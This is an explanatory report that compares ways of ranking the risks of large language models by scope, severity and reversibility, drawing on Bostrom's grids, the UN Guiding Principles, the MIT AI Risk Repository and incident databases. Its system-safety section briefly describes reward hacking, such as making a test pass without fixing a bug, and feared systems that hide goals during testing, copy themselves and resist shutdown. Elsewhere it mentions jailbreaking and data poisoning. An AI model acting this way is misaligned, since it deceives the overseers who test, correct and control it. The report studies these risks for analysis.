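# Risks from large language models, classified by scope and severity

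## Scope, severity and reversibility: the terms and the grid

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write replies to whatever a person types. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. When developers connect an LLM to tools, it can act as well as write. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls such a system an "AI agent", meaning one that plans, carries out multi-step tasks and takes actions such as creating files or acting on the web, with little or no human oversight. A person can ignore a bad answer from an LLM, but an agent that makes the same mistake may delete a file before anyone checks its work.

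Researchers, regulators and companies sort the risks of large language models (LLMs) by scope (how many people a harm would reach), severity (how badly it would hurt each of them) and reversibility (whether they could recover). Three hypothetical cases differ widely on these measures. A patient asks a chatbot how much of a drug to take, gets an answer ten times too high and takes that dose. A large employer uses an LLM to screen a million job applicants, and the model scores members of one group very slightly lower. Someone with laboratory training and a grudge gets an LLM's help in making a pathogen, releases it and starts a pandemic.

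Ranking the overdose, the screening and the pathogen requires weighing the number of people affected against how severely each is harmed, and weighing both against the chance that the harm happens. The overdose may kill one person. The screening affects a great many people, most of whom will never notice. The pathogen could kill people on every continent, though quite possibly nobody will ever manage to make it.

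### Harm, hazard and risk

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how AI developers can argue that a system is safe, takes its basic terms from safety engineering. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A chatbot that would give wrong drug doses is a hazard from its release, even if no one has asked it about a drug. If someone follows its advice and is poisoned, the poisoning is a harm. The risk depends on how likely and how severe such a poisoning would be, so it can be small despite the hazard if, for instance, pharmacists catch nearly all such mistakes.

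Professions differ in what they count as harm. Safety engineers, according to the same paper, look for physical and environmental harm and, increasingly, for some psychological harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, covers much more. It defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The biased screening causes no physical injury, so safety engineers might not count it as harm, but it is an AI incident under the OECD definition if it violates the applicants' rights.

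Four more terms describe the size of a harm or a risk. Scope is how many people a harm reaches, including people in later generations. Severity is how badly it hurts each of them. Reversibility is how far, how fast and at what cost those people can get back to their earlier position. Overall seriousness is where a risk ranks on scope, severity, reversibility and probability combined. OECD's *Name it to tame it*, an article on the same definitions, lists reversibility as a separate dimension of harm, alongside the potential to recur. It also notes that financial losses and the number of people a harm reaches can be added up, but reputational and psychological harm are much harder to quantify.

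"Severity" is used in two senses. The engineers' formula defines risk by probability and severity alone, so severity covers everything about a harm except its probability, including the number of victims. Other writers use it only for how badly each person is harmed.

### Bostrom's grid of 2002

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) described the magnitude of a risk by its scope (the size of the group at risk), its intensity (how badly it would affect each individual in the group) and its probability. He used scope and intensity as the two axes of a grid.

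The grid classifies risks by scope, which can be personal, local or global, and by intensity, which can be endurable or terminal. Global scope covers all of humankind and its successors. An endurable risk may cause great destruction, but people can recover from the damage or find ways to cope with it. A terminal risk either annihilates its targets or irreversibly cripples them, putting the kind of life they hoped for largely out of reach. Bostrom gave examples for five of the grid's six cells.

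| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | X |
| Local | Recession in a country | Genocide |
| Personal | Stolen car | Fatal car crash |

The X marks existential risk: an outcome that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential.

Bostrom's "terminal" category includes more than death. For one person, he counted permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence, and for a people, permanent enslavement. He classed major worldwide recessions, and even a Nazi-style Reich that lasted for a decade, as "endurable" because humanity could eventually recover, but he added that endurable does not mean acceptable. He also noted that such a Reich could be terminal for many individuals and for the ethnic groups it persecuted. The same event therefore belongs in several cells of the grid,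 depending on whose fate is being considered. Similarly, he held that a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not be an existential risk, though it might be a terminal one for the cities most likely to be targets.

*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, argues that Bostrom is too tied to his own selective criteria for what counts as truly existential, and that the field he helped to found pays remarkably little attention to the large body of research on the history and prevention of genocide. This seems only partly right as an objection to the grid itself. The grid places genocide in the terminal column, at the same intensity as X, so the layout doesn't present it as minor. But X is the only one of the six cells with a name and a research field of its own, and readers who look for it first can easily overlook genocide in the cell below.

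### The grid of 2013

Bostrom redrew the scheme in a paper that the journal *Global Policy* published in 2013. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, as the author's own version is dated, renamed intensity "severity" and added levels to both axes. Scope now runs through five:

- personal: one person;
- local: a geographical region or a distinct group;
- global: the entire human population or a large part of it;
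- trans-generational: humanity for numerous generations;
- pan-generational: humanity over all, or almost all, future generations.

Severity has three levels. Imperceptible harm is barely noticeable. Endurable harm is significant but does not completely ruin quality of life. Crushing harm means death or a permanent and drastic reduction of quality of life. Existential risks are those with at least crushing severity and at least pan-generational scope. They include both extinction and the permanent stagnation of a surviving civilisation far below what it could have achieved. In a note, Bostrom remarked that one could extend both axes, to a "cosmic" scope beyond humanity's own future and a "hellish" severity worse than death, but he did not develop the idea.

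Probability is the third axis, which one can imagine rising out of the page. Bostrom meant by it the confidence that a reasonable observer should have, on present evidence, that the harm will occur. An empty cave is unsafe in this sense if you cannot tell whether a lion lives in it. It follows that a probability can change without any change in the world, simply because someone has learned something. It also follows that doubt about one's own analysis belongs in the number. Suppose an analysis A finds that a catastrophe X is extremely unlikely. The probability to use is then

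P(X) = P(X | A is sound) × P(A is sound) + P(X | A is flawed) × P(A is flawed).

Suppose the estimated chance of a catastrophe is one in a million, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the analysis is seriously flawed. If it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a hundred. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate, so most of the risk comes from the chance that the reasoning is wrong. This is usually the case for harms with no track record, such as a pandemic that begins with a chatbot's help.

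The grid rests on a standard of value that Bostrom stated explicitly. He assumed that lives usually have significant positive value, that two similar lives have twice the value of one, and that the value of a life of a given length and quality does not depend on when it occurs or on whether the person already exists. The last assumption allows scope to extend to future generations. Someone who rejects it can still use the lower part of the grid.

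### Placing the three harms

The overdose is personal in scope, and its severity depends on what the drug does. The harm is endurable if the patient spends two bad days in hospital, and crushing if the patient dies or comes home with lasting brain damage. The hazard is the same in both cases, including the wording of the chatbot's answer.

The screening is harder to classify. Suppose that 200,000 of the million applicants belong to the disfavoured group, and that the bias lowers each one's chance of an interview from 20 to 19 per cent. The scope is local, because the other applicants lose nothing and the 200,000 form a distinct group. For each of them, a drop of one percentage point is imperceptible. But across the group, about 2,000 people lose an interview that they would otherwise have had, and some of them lose a job, which is an endurable harm. Nobody can tell which 2,000 they are. Both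 descriptions are true, but they put the same event in different columns. An auditor who looks at rejected applications one at a time will classify the harm as imperceptible.

Repetition can make such a harm worse. BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Impact Assessment* (2025), a guide to assessing generative AI from an organisation that carries out such assessments for companies, calls these "cumulative impacts". Its example is an image generator that reproduces a harmful gender stereotype. One such picture does little damage, but a steady supply reaches many more viewers, and BSR suggests that over time it could contribute to a rise in gender-based violence. The guide presents this as a possibility to look out for and does not measure it. The same mechanism applies to hiring. If many employers buy the same screening model, the same people lose the same percentage point every time they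 apply.

The pandemic is global, and for those it kills it is crushing. Its severity for humankind as a whole depends on how many it kills. World population kept growing through the last century despite the Spanish flu and two world wars, which are barely visible on Bostrom's chart of it. A released pathogen would belong in the corner marked X only if it ended humanity or permanently wrecked its prospects. In 2002 Bostrom listed an engineered "doomsday virus", combining long latency with high virulence and mortality, among the ways that might happen. As evidence, he cited Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for pest control and accidentally produced a mousepox strain that killed all unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones. The accident is good evidence that lethal results can surprise the researchers who produce them, but much weaker evidence that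 someone could build a human virus of the same kind. It also long predates LLMs.

The pandemic also shows how the grid simplifies severity. Each risk gets one level, although the same event can harm some people far more than others. A disease that infects half the world and kills one in a hundred of the infected is crushing for tens of millions of people, endurable for billions and imperceptible for others, but the chart shows it as a single dot.

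Bostrom's rule is that, at equal probability, a risk is more serious the further it lies towards the upper right of the grid, where scope and severity are both greater. The rule ranks two risks only when one is at least as high as the other on both axes. It places the pandemic above the screening, which is lower on both, and above the fatal overdose, which is equally severe but narrower in scope. It can't rank the fatal overdose (personal, crushing) against the screening (local, imperceptible), because each is higher on one axis. Ranking the pandemic first also depends on the probabilities being equal, which they plainly are not. Any further ranking requires a way to weigh the number of people affected against how badly each is harmed. Bostrom based one on his assumptions about value and concluded that existential risks should come first.

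### Where reversibility went

Neither grid has an axis for reversibility. In 2002 Bostrom made it part of intensity, where a harm is endurable rather than terminal if its victims can recover or cope. A decade of tyranny is endurable on that scheme because it ends. One axis therefore has to measure both how severe a harm is and whether it can be undone, though a harm can be permanent without being severe. If a chatbot discloses someone's medical history to their colleagues, the harm is permanent because nobody can make the colleagues forget, but it need not ruin the person's life. It has to go in the endurable column, beside the stolen car, which the police may return.

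In 2013 he took recovery out of the definition of "endurable" and divided permanence between the two axes. Permanence within one life stayed in severity, since crushing harm covers a *permanent* and drastic loss of quality of life. Permanence for humanity moved to scope, because a harm that never ends affects every later generation. This is neater and works well for existential risk, since a loss from which humanity never recovers is pan-generational almost by definition. But it can fail to separate ordinary harms that are soon repaired from those that last for years. An employer who finds the bias within a week and invites the missing 2,000 to interview has caused much less damage than one who finds it after three years, yet both cases could occupy the same cell on the 2013 grid.

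### The test in human rights practice

All three dimensions also appear in a separate tradition of guidance for companies. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in June 2011. The principles are not legally binding in themselves, but they set the standard of conduct that the UN expects of every business. Under the commentary to Principle 14, the severity of an impact depends on its "scale, scope and irremediable character".

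A companion guide, the United Nations' *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), explains the terms. Scale is the gravity of the impact. Scope is the number of people it affects or will affect, including those who feel the effects later, as with environmental damage. Irremediability means any limits on the ability to restore people to a situation at least equivalent to their situation before the impact. Money counts only to the extent that it can achieve this. A payment to the dead patient's family does not make the overdose remediable, but back pay may partly restore a rejected applicant's position. Delay can also make an impact harder to remedy. In the guide's example, unfairly dismissed workers may have to move away for other work if the remedy takes too long, which makes it harder to reinstate them. Principle 24 therefore includes harms that delay would make irremediable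 among those that a company should address first.

An impact needs only one of the three characteristics to count as severe, though according to the guide they tend to occur together, because impacts of great scale or scope are often hard to remedy. A fatal overdose with a single victim qualifies because it is grave and irremediable. The screening may well qualify on scope alone, and the pandemic has all three characteristics. If all three cases are severe, the label cannot rank them. The Guiding Principles treat severity as relative to the other impacts a company has found.

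Probability matters less in the UN guide than in Bostrom's scheme. The guide treats severity as the dominant factor, and a company may not rank a severe impact lower merely because it is unlikely. The test also has no special level for harm to all future generations. Human extinction would rate highest on all three criteria, but the guide was written with mines, factories and supply chains in mind.

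The two vocabularies overlap just enough to mislead.

| What it measures | Bostrom | UN Guiding Principles |
|---|---|---|
| How many people a harm reaches | Scope | Scope |
| How badly it hurts each of them | Intensity (2002), severity (2013) | Scale |
| Whether they can recover | No separate term: part of intensity (2002), split between severity and scope (2013) | Irremediable character |
| The size of the whole harm, leaving probability aside | Position on the grid | Severity |
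| How likely it is | Probability, a third axis | Probability, secondary to severity |

"Scale" is the easiest term to misread, because in everyday English a large-scale harm has many victims, while in the UN's usage it is a grave one. "Severity" can lead to more serious misunderstandings. A philosopher who follows Bostrom can call the biased screening a harm of very low severity and a human rights assessor can call it severe, even if they agree on all the facts of the case.

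## The main risk areas found in reviews of the literature

Researchers have identified the risks of AI mostly through taxonomies, which divide them into categories and describe each one. So many taxonomies now exist that reviewers have begun to merge them. One merged catalogue, the MIT AI Risk Repository, holds 1,725 entries grouped by subject, such as privacy or misinformation. A risk's subject gives some indication of how the harm comes about and who might prevent it, but little indication of the harm's size, because one subject can include both a passing annoyance and a mass killing.

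### How researchers compile a catalogue

The Repository grew out of an earlier list from the AI laboratory DeepMind. For *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) gathered risks between autumn 2020 and summer 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. They drew on research on AI ethics, AI safety, linguistics, and race and gender studies, on news reports and civil society organisations, and on their own experience. *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, a later conference paper by Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022), describes workshops in which DeepMind researchers from several disciplines tried to foresee what might go wrong, and a literature review that then filled the gaps.

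Both papers list 21 risks in six areas: discrimination and toxic language; information hazards, meaning leaks of private or dangerous information; misinformation; malicious uses; human-computer interaction; and harm to jobs, fair access and the environment. They label a risk "observed" if it had already appeared in language models, and "anticipated" if it had not but the researchers thought it likely enough to merit attention. The researchers expected more anticipated risks to become observed over time. The labels reflect how much evidence there was at the time of writing, not how severe the harm is, so a model producing an insult counts as an observed risk even if the insult does little harm.

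Weidinger and colleagues left out risks that depend on capabilities several years away or on a superintelligence, so their list does not cover the most extreme harms, in the corner of Bostrom's grid marked X. They also left out most harms that arise during training, such as poor working conditions for the people who label the data, and they did not weigh risks against benefits.

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, set out to merge the published lists. Their searches and consultations produced 17,288 records. Software that learned from the reviewers' choices ranked the records by likely relevance, and the reviewers stopped after 7,945, when further screening seemed unlikely to find anything relevant. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Experts and members of the public have since recommended another 122, of which 31 qualified, bringing the total to 74.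 MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) records 43 frameworks in August 2024 and later additions of 13, 9 and 9. The *About Us* page on the project's website (MIT AI Risk Initiative) still gives "more than 65".

The team copied every risk verbatim from each document and sorted the entries using best-fit framework synthesis. In this method, reviewers sort entries into an existing taxonomy, change the categories where entries do not fit, and repeat until nearly all of them do. The team started with the 2022 DeepMind taxonomy because it was among the most cited and most comprehensive. The entries that most often failed to fit concerned failures of AI systems, attacks on those systems, and competition or weak regulation. The team revised the taxonomy to include them, which turned its six areas into seven domains with 24 subdomains. They could classify 1,506 of the 1,725 entries.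 The rest were too vague or did not describe a risk.

A separate classification, the Causal Taxonomy, sorts the risks by who or what causes the harm, whether it is intended, and whether it happens before or after the system's release. Slattery and colleagues found that 42 per cent of the risks in the literature are attributed to AI systems and 38 per cent to people, while 35 per cent are presented as intentional and the same share as unintentional.

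The seven domains are defined by different criteria. Misinformation is a kind of content, malicious use depends on someone's intent, and human-computer interaction is a way of using the system. One event can therefore belong to several domains. The drug overdose described earlier fits at least four, since the Repository lists misleading advice about medical drugs under misinformation, hazardous advice under toxic content, misplaced trust in an emergency under human-computer interaction, and errors in critical uses under system failures. The coders still had to put each entry in the single most relevant category.

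### Harm from what a model writes

An LLM learns to continue text as people would, and people have written a great deal that is insulting or prejudiced. Weidinger and colleagues point out that the more faithfully a model mirrors its training text, the more of this prejudice it reproduces. In one test they report, GPT-3, a model from 2020, linked "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23 per cent of cases. The figure illustrates the mechanism but does not show how today's models would score. Weidinger and colleagues call it representational harm when a model demeans a group, and allocational harm when a group receives less of something, such as credit or jobs. Biased screening of job applicants is a typical allocational harm. They add that an auditor can miss some bias because it is "distributional", which means that no single output reveals it. If a model writes fantasy stories in which the villains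 are always men, the bias is visible only across many stories.

Harms from discrimination and toxic language range from brief discomfort at a rude reply to deaths, which can result from text that incites violence. Between these extremes, Slattery and colleagues list refused mortgages and unjust arrests. These also differ in how reversible they are, since a bank can reconsider a loan but a wrongly arrested person cannot recover months spent in jail. The number of people affected varies just as much. Weidinger and colleagues note that more than 80 million people speak Javanese, yet nobody had made a systematic effort to create labelled training data for it. A poorer chatbot is a small loss to each of those speakers.

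Privacy and security risks often start with sensitive information in the training data. A model may memorise names, addresses or medical records and repeat them to a stranger. It can also infer sensitive facts from patterns in what a user writes, which harms the user's privacy if the inference is correct. This domain also includes attacks on the system, such as poisoning the training data to alter a model's behaviour or writing a prompt that gets the model to ignore its safety rules (jailbreaking).

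If a chatbot gives a stranger someone's home address, this is a nuisance for most people but could be fatal for someone hiding from a violent former partner. A weakness in a programming tool that many companies use could expose millions of people at once. Engineers may fix the weakness within hours, but they cannot recall data that somebody has already copied. The domain also shows why catalogues need definitions. Slattery and colleagues found that "privacy" means protection from leaks in one framework and freedom from government surveillance in another. They classify surveillance under malicious actors.

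LLMs produce misinformation because they generate text from the probabilities of words, and probable text can be false. Weidinger and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-3 often answered questions with a common name such as "America" when the right answer was a rare one, such as a town in Namibia. Outdated training data and training that teaches a model to agree with its user can also cause errors. This domain covers only accidental falsehoods, and lies that people use a model to spread are classified under malicious actors.

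The same kind of error can lead a model to give the wrong date for a film or ten times the correct dose of a drug. The first is trivial and takes one message to correct, while the second can kill. Better models do not necessarily make the worst errors less harmful. Weidinger and colleagues warn that when a model's answers improve in some tasks, users may become readier to believe its mistakes in others. Errors then become rarer, but users are more likely to act on each one, so the total harm could rise or fall.

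The domain also includes harm to whole societies. Slattery and colleagues write that if AI systems tailor information to each user, groups of people may end up with very different ideas of what is true and find it harder to settle questions such as climate policy or public health. Each person would hardly notice the change, and a society could take years to rebuild lost trust. The mechanism is plausible, but Slattery and colleagues describe the harm only as a possibility and do not estimate its size.

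### Harm through the people who use a model

Most malicious uses are older than LLMs, but a model makes them cheaper, or possible for people who lack the skill. A fraudster who once sent the same clumsy message to thousands of people can now send each of them a fluent one that mentions their employer and imitates a colleague's style. Slattery and colleagues found that the most common combination in the literature was of this type, with a human cause, an intention to harm, and a system already on the market. It accounted for 18 per cent of all risks.

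No other domain covers a wider range of scope and severity than misuse. It includes a student handing in a chatbot's essay, a scammer using a cloned voice to take a pensioner's savings, and an attacker releasing a pathogen. A bank may refund stolen money, but a victim of faked sexual images can keep losing jobs and friends even after everyone knows the images are fake.

Evidence for the most severe misuse needs particular care when it comes from a review. As an example of how AI could speed up weapons work, Slattery and colleagues write that a small pharmaceutical company used generative AI in 2022 "to develop 40,000 chemical nerve agents" in less than six hours. The software was a specialised drug-discovery program, not an LLM. It proposed designs for toxic molecules, and nobody made the substances. The case supports the claim that software can speed up the search for dangerous designs,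 but it doesn't show how much an LLM would help someone produce and release a weapon.

Harm can also occur when users mean well. When a program converses fluently, people tend to attribute human qualities to it, trust it beyond its abilities and tell it more than they otherwise would. The Repository gives the example of a person in a mental health crisis who has formed a bond with a chatbot and asks it for psychotherapy. An insensitive answer could put that person in immediate danger. A milder example in the same domain is someone following a poor recipe from a chatbot.

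The risks in this domain grow in scope as reliance on AI becomes habitual. Slattery and colleagues describe people who withdraw from friends in favour of AI companions, or who stop practising critical thinking because a system does it for them. They also describe organisations that hand decisions to AI to save money or keep up with competitors. One user can break a habit fairly easily, but a profession that has stopped training people to work without AI would need years to restore the skill, and by then there might be few people left to teach it.

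### Harm from wide use and from the system itself

Language models can cause socioeconomic and environmental harm even when they work correctly and no one intends harm. A translator, for example, can lose work to a model that translates well and costs less. Weidinger and colleagues trace the risks in this area to widely used applications that benefit some groups more than others, and include the environmental harm from running the models. Slattery and colleagues add the concentration of power in the few companies or governments that can afford to build the most capable systems. They suggest that a totalitarian regime could use AI to maintain control and might then be extremely hard to dismantle.

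A translator's lost commission is personal and endurable, since the translator may replace it the next week. Mass unemployment would affect far more people and would be crushing for some of them. A regime that lasted for generations would be trans-generational in Bostrom's terms. Two of the six subdomains, "competitive dynamics" and "governance failure", do not fit on the grid because they are conditions that make other harms more likely. For instance, a company may cut its testing short and rush an unsafe model to market, but there is no harm to place on the grid until the model does something.

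The last domain, system safety and failures, covers many of the risks the DeepMind list left out. Its simplest subdomain is lack of capability or robustness, in which a system makes a mistake in a situation unlike any in its training. Another subdomain concerns AI that pursues goals its designers did not want. This can happen through reward hacking, in which a system learns to score well on its training measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. For example, a model might learn to make a software test pass without fixing the bug. Researchers whose work Slattery and colleagues reviewed fear that a far more capable system with the wrong goal could hide that goal during testing, gather money and computing power, copy itself elsewhere and resist being shut down.

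Systems can also fail together even when each works as intended. In an experiment cited in the Repository, driving models trained on American and Indian customs for giving way to emergency vehicles blocked the road in 77.5 per cent of scenarios, although all had the goal of clearing a path. LLM agents from different companies could fail in the same way if they follow conflicting conventions.

An agent that deletes a file with a backup causes a personal, barely perceptible harm, which its user can undo in a minute. An AI system that permanently escaped human control could belong in the corner marked X. The domain also includes the mistreatment of AI systems that turn out to be capable of suffering. This risk has no place on the grid, because scope is measured by the number of people affected. Whether scope should also include AI systems depends on who can be harmed, which can't be determined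 by counting affected users.

### The domains on the grid

The table below places one small and one large harm from each domain on Bostrom's grid, using the 2013 levels of scope and severity. The placements are this report's own interpretation, because neither catalogue places its categories on the grid. The large harms are possibilities, and their inclusion doesn't indicate how probable they are.

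| Domain | A small harm | A large harm | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | One user reads a mild insult (personal, imperceptible) | A model's text helps to incite killings of an ethnic group (local, crushing) | An employer can repeat an interview; deaths are final |
| Privacy and security | A stranger learns someone's birthday (personal, imperceptible) | Attackers take over AI systems that hospitals in many countries depend on (global, crushing for some) | Engineers can mend the flaw, but nobody can recall a secret |
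| Misinformation | A chatbot gives the wrong date for a film (personal, imperceptible) | False medical advice spreads worldwide during an epidemic (global, crushing for some) | A correction takes seconds; lost trust may take years to return |
| Malicious actors | A student submits a chatbot's essay (personal, imperceptible) | An attacker starts a pandemic that ends humanity (pan-generational, crushing) | A bank can refund a fraud; extinction is final |
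| Human-computer interaction | A user follows a poor recipe (personal, imperceptible) | Institutions lose the ability to decide without AI (trans-generational, endurable or crushing) | One person can drop a habit; a society may have lost the skills it needs |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | A translator loses one commission (personal, endurable) | A regime uses AI to stay in power for generations (trans-generational, crushing) | New work may replace the old; an entrenched regime may be very hard to remove |
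| System safety and failures | An agent deletes a file that has a backup (personal, imperceptible) | An AI system permanently takes control from humanity (pan-generational, crushing) | The user restores the file; the loss of control is permanent by definition |

Every domain starts near the lower left of the grid and reaches the column for crushing harm in at least one scenario, so no domain as a whole outranks another. Malicious use includes a deliberately caused pandemic, which is far graver than anything most people associate with misinformation. But misinformation can also lead to a fatal overdose, which is graver than a plagiarised essay, a minor case of malicious use. Someone who ranks misinformation below malicious use is probably comparing a mild example of the first with a severe example of the second, and a different pair of examples could reverse the ranking.

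Ranking domains by total expected harm, with each harm multiplied by its probability and the results added up, is possible in principle but difficult in practice. It requires a probability for every scenario, including those that have never happened, and a few extreme scenarios could decide the whole sum. The ranking would also depend on where the compilers drew the boundaries between domains. Moving deliberate disinformation from malicious actors to misinformation, for example, would make one domain more serious and the other less, even though the risks themselves were unchanged. The subdomains are narrower, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. One subdomain covers cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, so it includes both a crude computer virus and a biological attack.

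A meaningful ranking has to compare specific scenarios rather than broad categories such as "misinformation". For example, "a chatbot with a million users gives the wrong dose for a common drug, and pharmacists catch nine mistakes in ten" is specific enough to rank, and its rank can be revised if pharmacists turn out to catch fewer.

### Catalogues that sort by something else

*Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) groups impacts by their reach, which is closer to sorting them by size than grouping by subject is. (Foundation models are large models, including LLMs, that developers adapt to many purposes.) Its three levels resemble Bostrom's scope axis but add biospheric impacts, which can affect the living world as well as people. The overdose and the screening now go into separate groups. But an insult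 and a fatal overdose are both individual impacts, so readers must still judge severity and reversibility case by case.

*LLM Harms: A Taxonomy and Discussion* groups harms by the stage of the model's life at which they arise. This is most useful for prevention, because different people are in charge of each stage. For instance, only a developer can remove private records from the training data, while a hospital decides whether its staff may use a chatbot for prescriptions. The stage at which harms arise is a poor guide to their size, since the overdose, the screening and the pandemic would all fall after release. In the Repository's coding by time of occurrence, 62 per cent of the risks fall after release and 13 per cent before it, with the rest unclear or spread over both.

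Other reviewers consider only large harms. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), by Risto Uuk and colleagues, draws on 86 papers to identify 13 categories of systemic risk, which roughly means risk to a society or economy as a whole. (In EU law the term has a narrower, technical meaning.) By the Repository's coding, the taxonomy covers 18 of the 24 subdomains, more than twice the usual number. It omits exposure to toxic content, unequal performance across groups, loss of privacy, false or misleading information, fraud and scams, and the devaluation of human effort. Most of these harms affect people one at a time. A wrong drug dose, for example, has no obvious place on a list of systemic risks, even if thousands of patients receive one.

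The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides risks into misuse, malfunction and systemic risk. The pathogen example is misuse, and the overdose example is a malfunction. The screening example is harder to place, because it looks like a malfunction in one company's software but like a systemic risk when most employers in a country have bought the same model. These categories are easy to remember and point towards different remedies, but they don't rank risks by severity, since "malfunction" can apply to both a wrong dose and a system that evades its operators. A framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, as the MIT AI Risk Repository summarises it, instead uses misuse, loss of control, accident and systemic risk. Listing loss of control separately from accidents distinguishes possible catastrophes from everyday errors, which makes the categories somewhat easier to rank.

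Some researchers score risks on several attributes instead of sorting them into a single set of categories. Chin (2025), described in the same update of the MIT AI Risk Repository, scores catastrophic risks on seven attributes, such as intent, reach and whether the harm grows linearly. The paper applies them to six risks, including cyberattacks and both sudden and gradual loss of control. It does not score severity, presumably because every risk it covers is already catastrophic. A scheme like this would also need severity and reversibility to cover the full range of harms, from minor errors to extinction.

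### What the counts measure

With 1,725 entries in a database, it is tempting to count them. Slattery and colleagues did so for each domain.

| Domain | Share of documents that name it | Share of all coded risks |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 70% | 14% |
| Privacy and security | 67% | 13% |
| Misinformation | 47% | 5% |
| Malicious actors | 73% | 16% |
| Human-computer interaction | 52% | 7% |
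| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 77% | 19% |
| System safety and failures | 78% | 26% |

These percentages measure which risks taxonomy writers have paid attention to, not how likely or severe those risks are. Sixty per cent of the documents name cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, and only 37 per cent name false or misleading information, although LLMs give false answers every day and nobody is known to have started a pandemic with one. Unfair discrimination appears in 63 per cent of the documents, but that does not make it more severe than mass harm from weapons.

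The counts are a rough measure even of attention. The coders put each entry in only one category, so entries on AI-generated disinformation went under malicious actors or misinformation but never both, which may partly explain why misinformation comes last. An author who splits a topic into ten small risks also adds ten entries instead of one. The 74 documents are not independent, either. The database includes the 2021 and 2022 versions of the DeepMind taxonomy and a later framework by some of the same researchers, and many other authors have cited the taxonomy. Only 13 of the documents are specifically about LLMs, and 27 do not define the type of AI they discuss.

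A low count may only mean that a topic is new or that a framework had a different purpose. The median framework covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest covers 20. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, does not cover discrimination, privacy or misinformation, as one would expect from its focus on catastrophe. Risks from interactions between AI systems appear in 7 per cent of the documents, and the welfare of AI systems appears in 3 per cent. The reviewers suggest that both deserve more attention, which is reasonable, but the case has to rest on arguments about the risks themselves, because a topic could have a low count either because it is neglected or because the risk is remote.

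Slattery and colleagues considered only documents in English and left out any that dealt with one sector, one place or one type of risk. This would have excluded a detailed study of medical chatbots, or of biological weapons alone, so the catalogue has the least detail in the areas specialists know best. They last searched systematically in April 2024 and added later documents only if someone recommended them. One person coded each entry, with discussion where needed, and nobody has yet tested whether outsiders would classify the risks the same way.

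Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they could not record how likely or severe each risk is, or how risks affect one another. Their sources would have made this difficult, because a taxonomy can name a risk without estimating its likelihood or severity. The wider project, the MIT AI Risk Initiative, now publishes rankings by 272 specialists to supply the missing ratings.

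## What incident records and case reports show

An incident record describes an actual event in which an AI system, or someone using one, hurt or nearly hurt somebody, whereas a catalogue of risks can include harms that have never happened. Researchers have collected thousands of these records and begun to grade them by severity. The records are the main ongoing account of what AI has done outside the laboratory, but they include only events that somebody noticed, connected with AI and reported.

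### How the databases collect cases

Members of the public and specialists submit reports, usually news stories, to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and the Responsible AI Collaborative, which maintains the database, reviews them. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor instead draws directly on the news and groups articles about AI incidents and hazards.

For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the OECD monitor and the AIID for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. In the OECD monitor, they found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about a general tendency rather than an event, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The nearly tenfold rise in raw entries was therefore based on only four cases.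 In the AIID, they found 2 matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025, of which six concerned individual people.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, pooled the two databases with a third, the AIAAIC Repository. They screened the OECD entries for actual harm and merged duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. Of these, 6,129 came from the OECD monitor alone. They counted an ongoing episode and any lawsuit or investigation that followed it as one incident. A faulty system that cuts off benefits to thousands of families therefore counts the same as a single cruel reply from a chatbot.

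### How the MIT tracker grades an incident

The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds the missing measure of size to the AIID's entries. According to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, a pipeline that Arcola AI built and runs uses an LLM to read the reports of each incident and rate the harm in 13 categories, on five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Ten of the categories come from a framework by CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University:

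- physical harm, including death;
- lost money;
- damaged property;
- damaged infrastructure;
- harm to the environment;
- malicious or toxic content;
- unequal treatment of different groups;
- violations of human or civil rights;
- harm to democracy;
- loss of privacy.

The tracker adds psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. CSET's framework also distinguishes harm that occurred from harm that may occur, and tangible harm from intangible harm, which has no material or physical effect. CSET considers data on tangible harm more consistent because people can observe such harm directly.

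*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes an early version of the tool. In one request, the LLM summarised the incident, listed the reported harms by category and assigned a risk domain. In a separate request, it rated the severity of each harm using only that list, because Mylius had found that including the original commentary contributed to wrong ratings. The LLM also wrote a short justification for each decision so that a person could trace mistakes.

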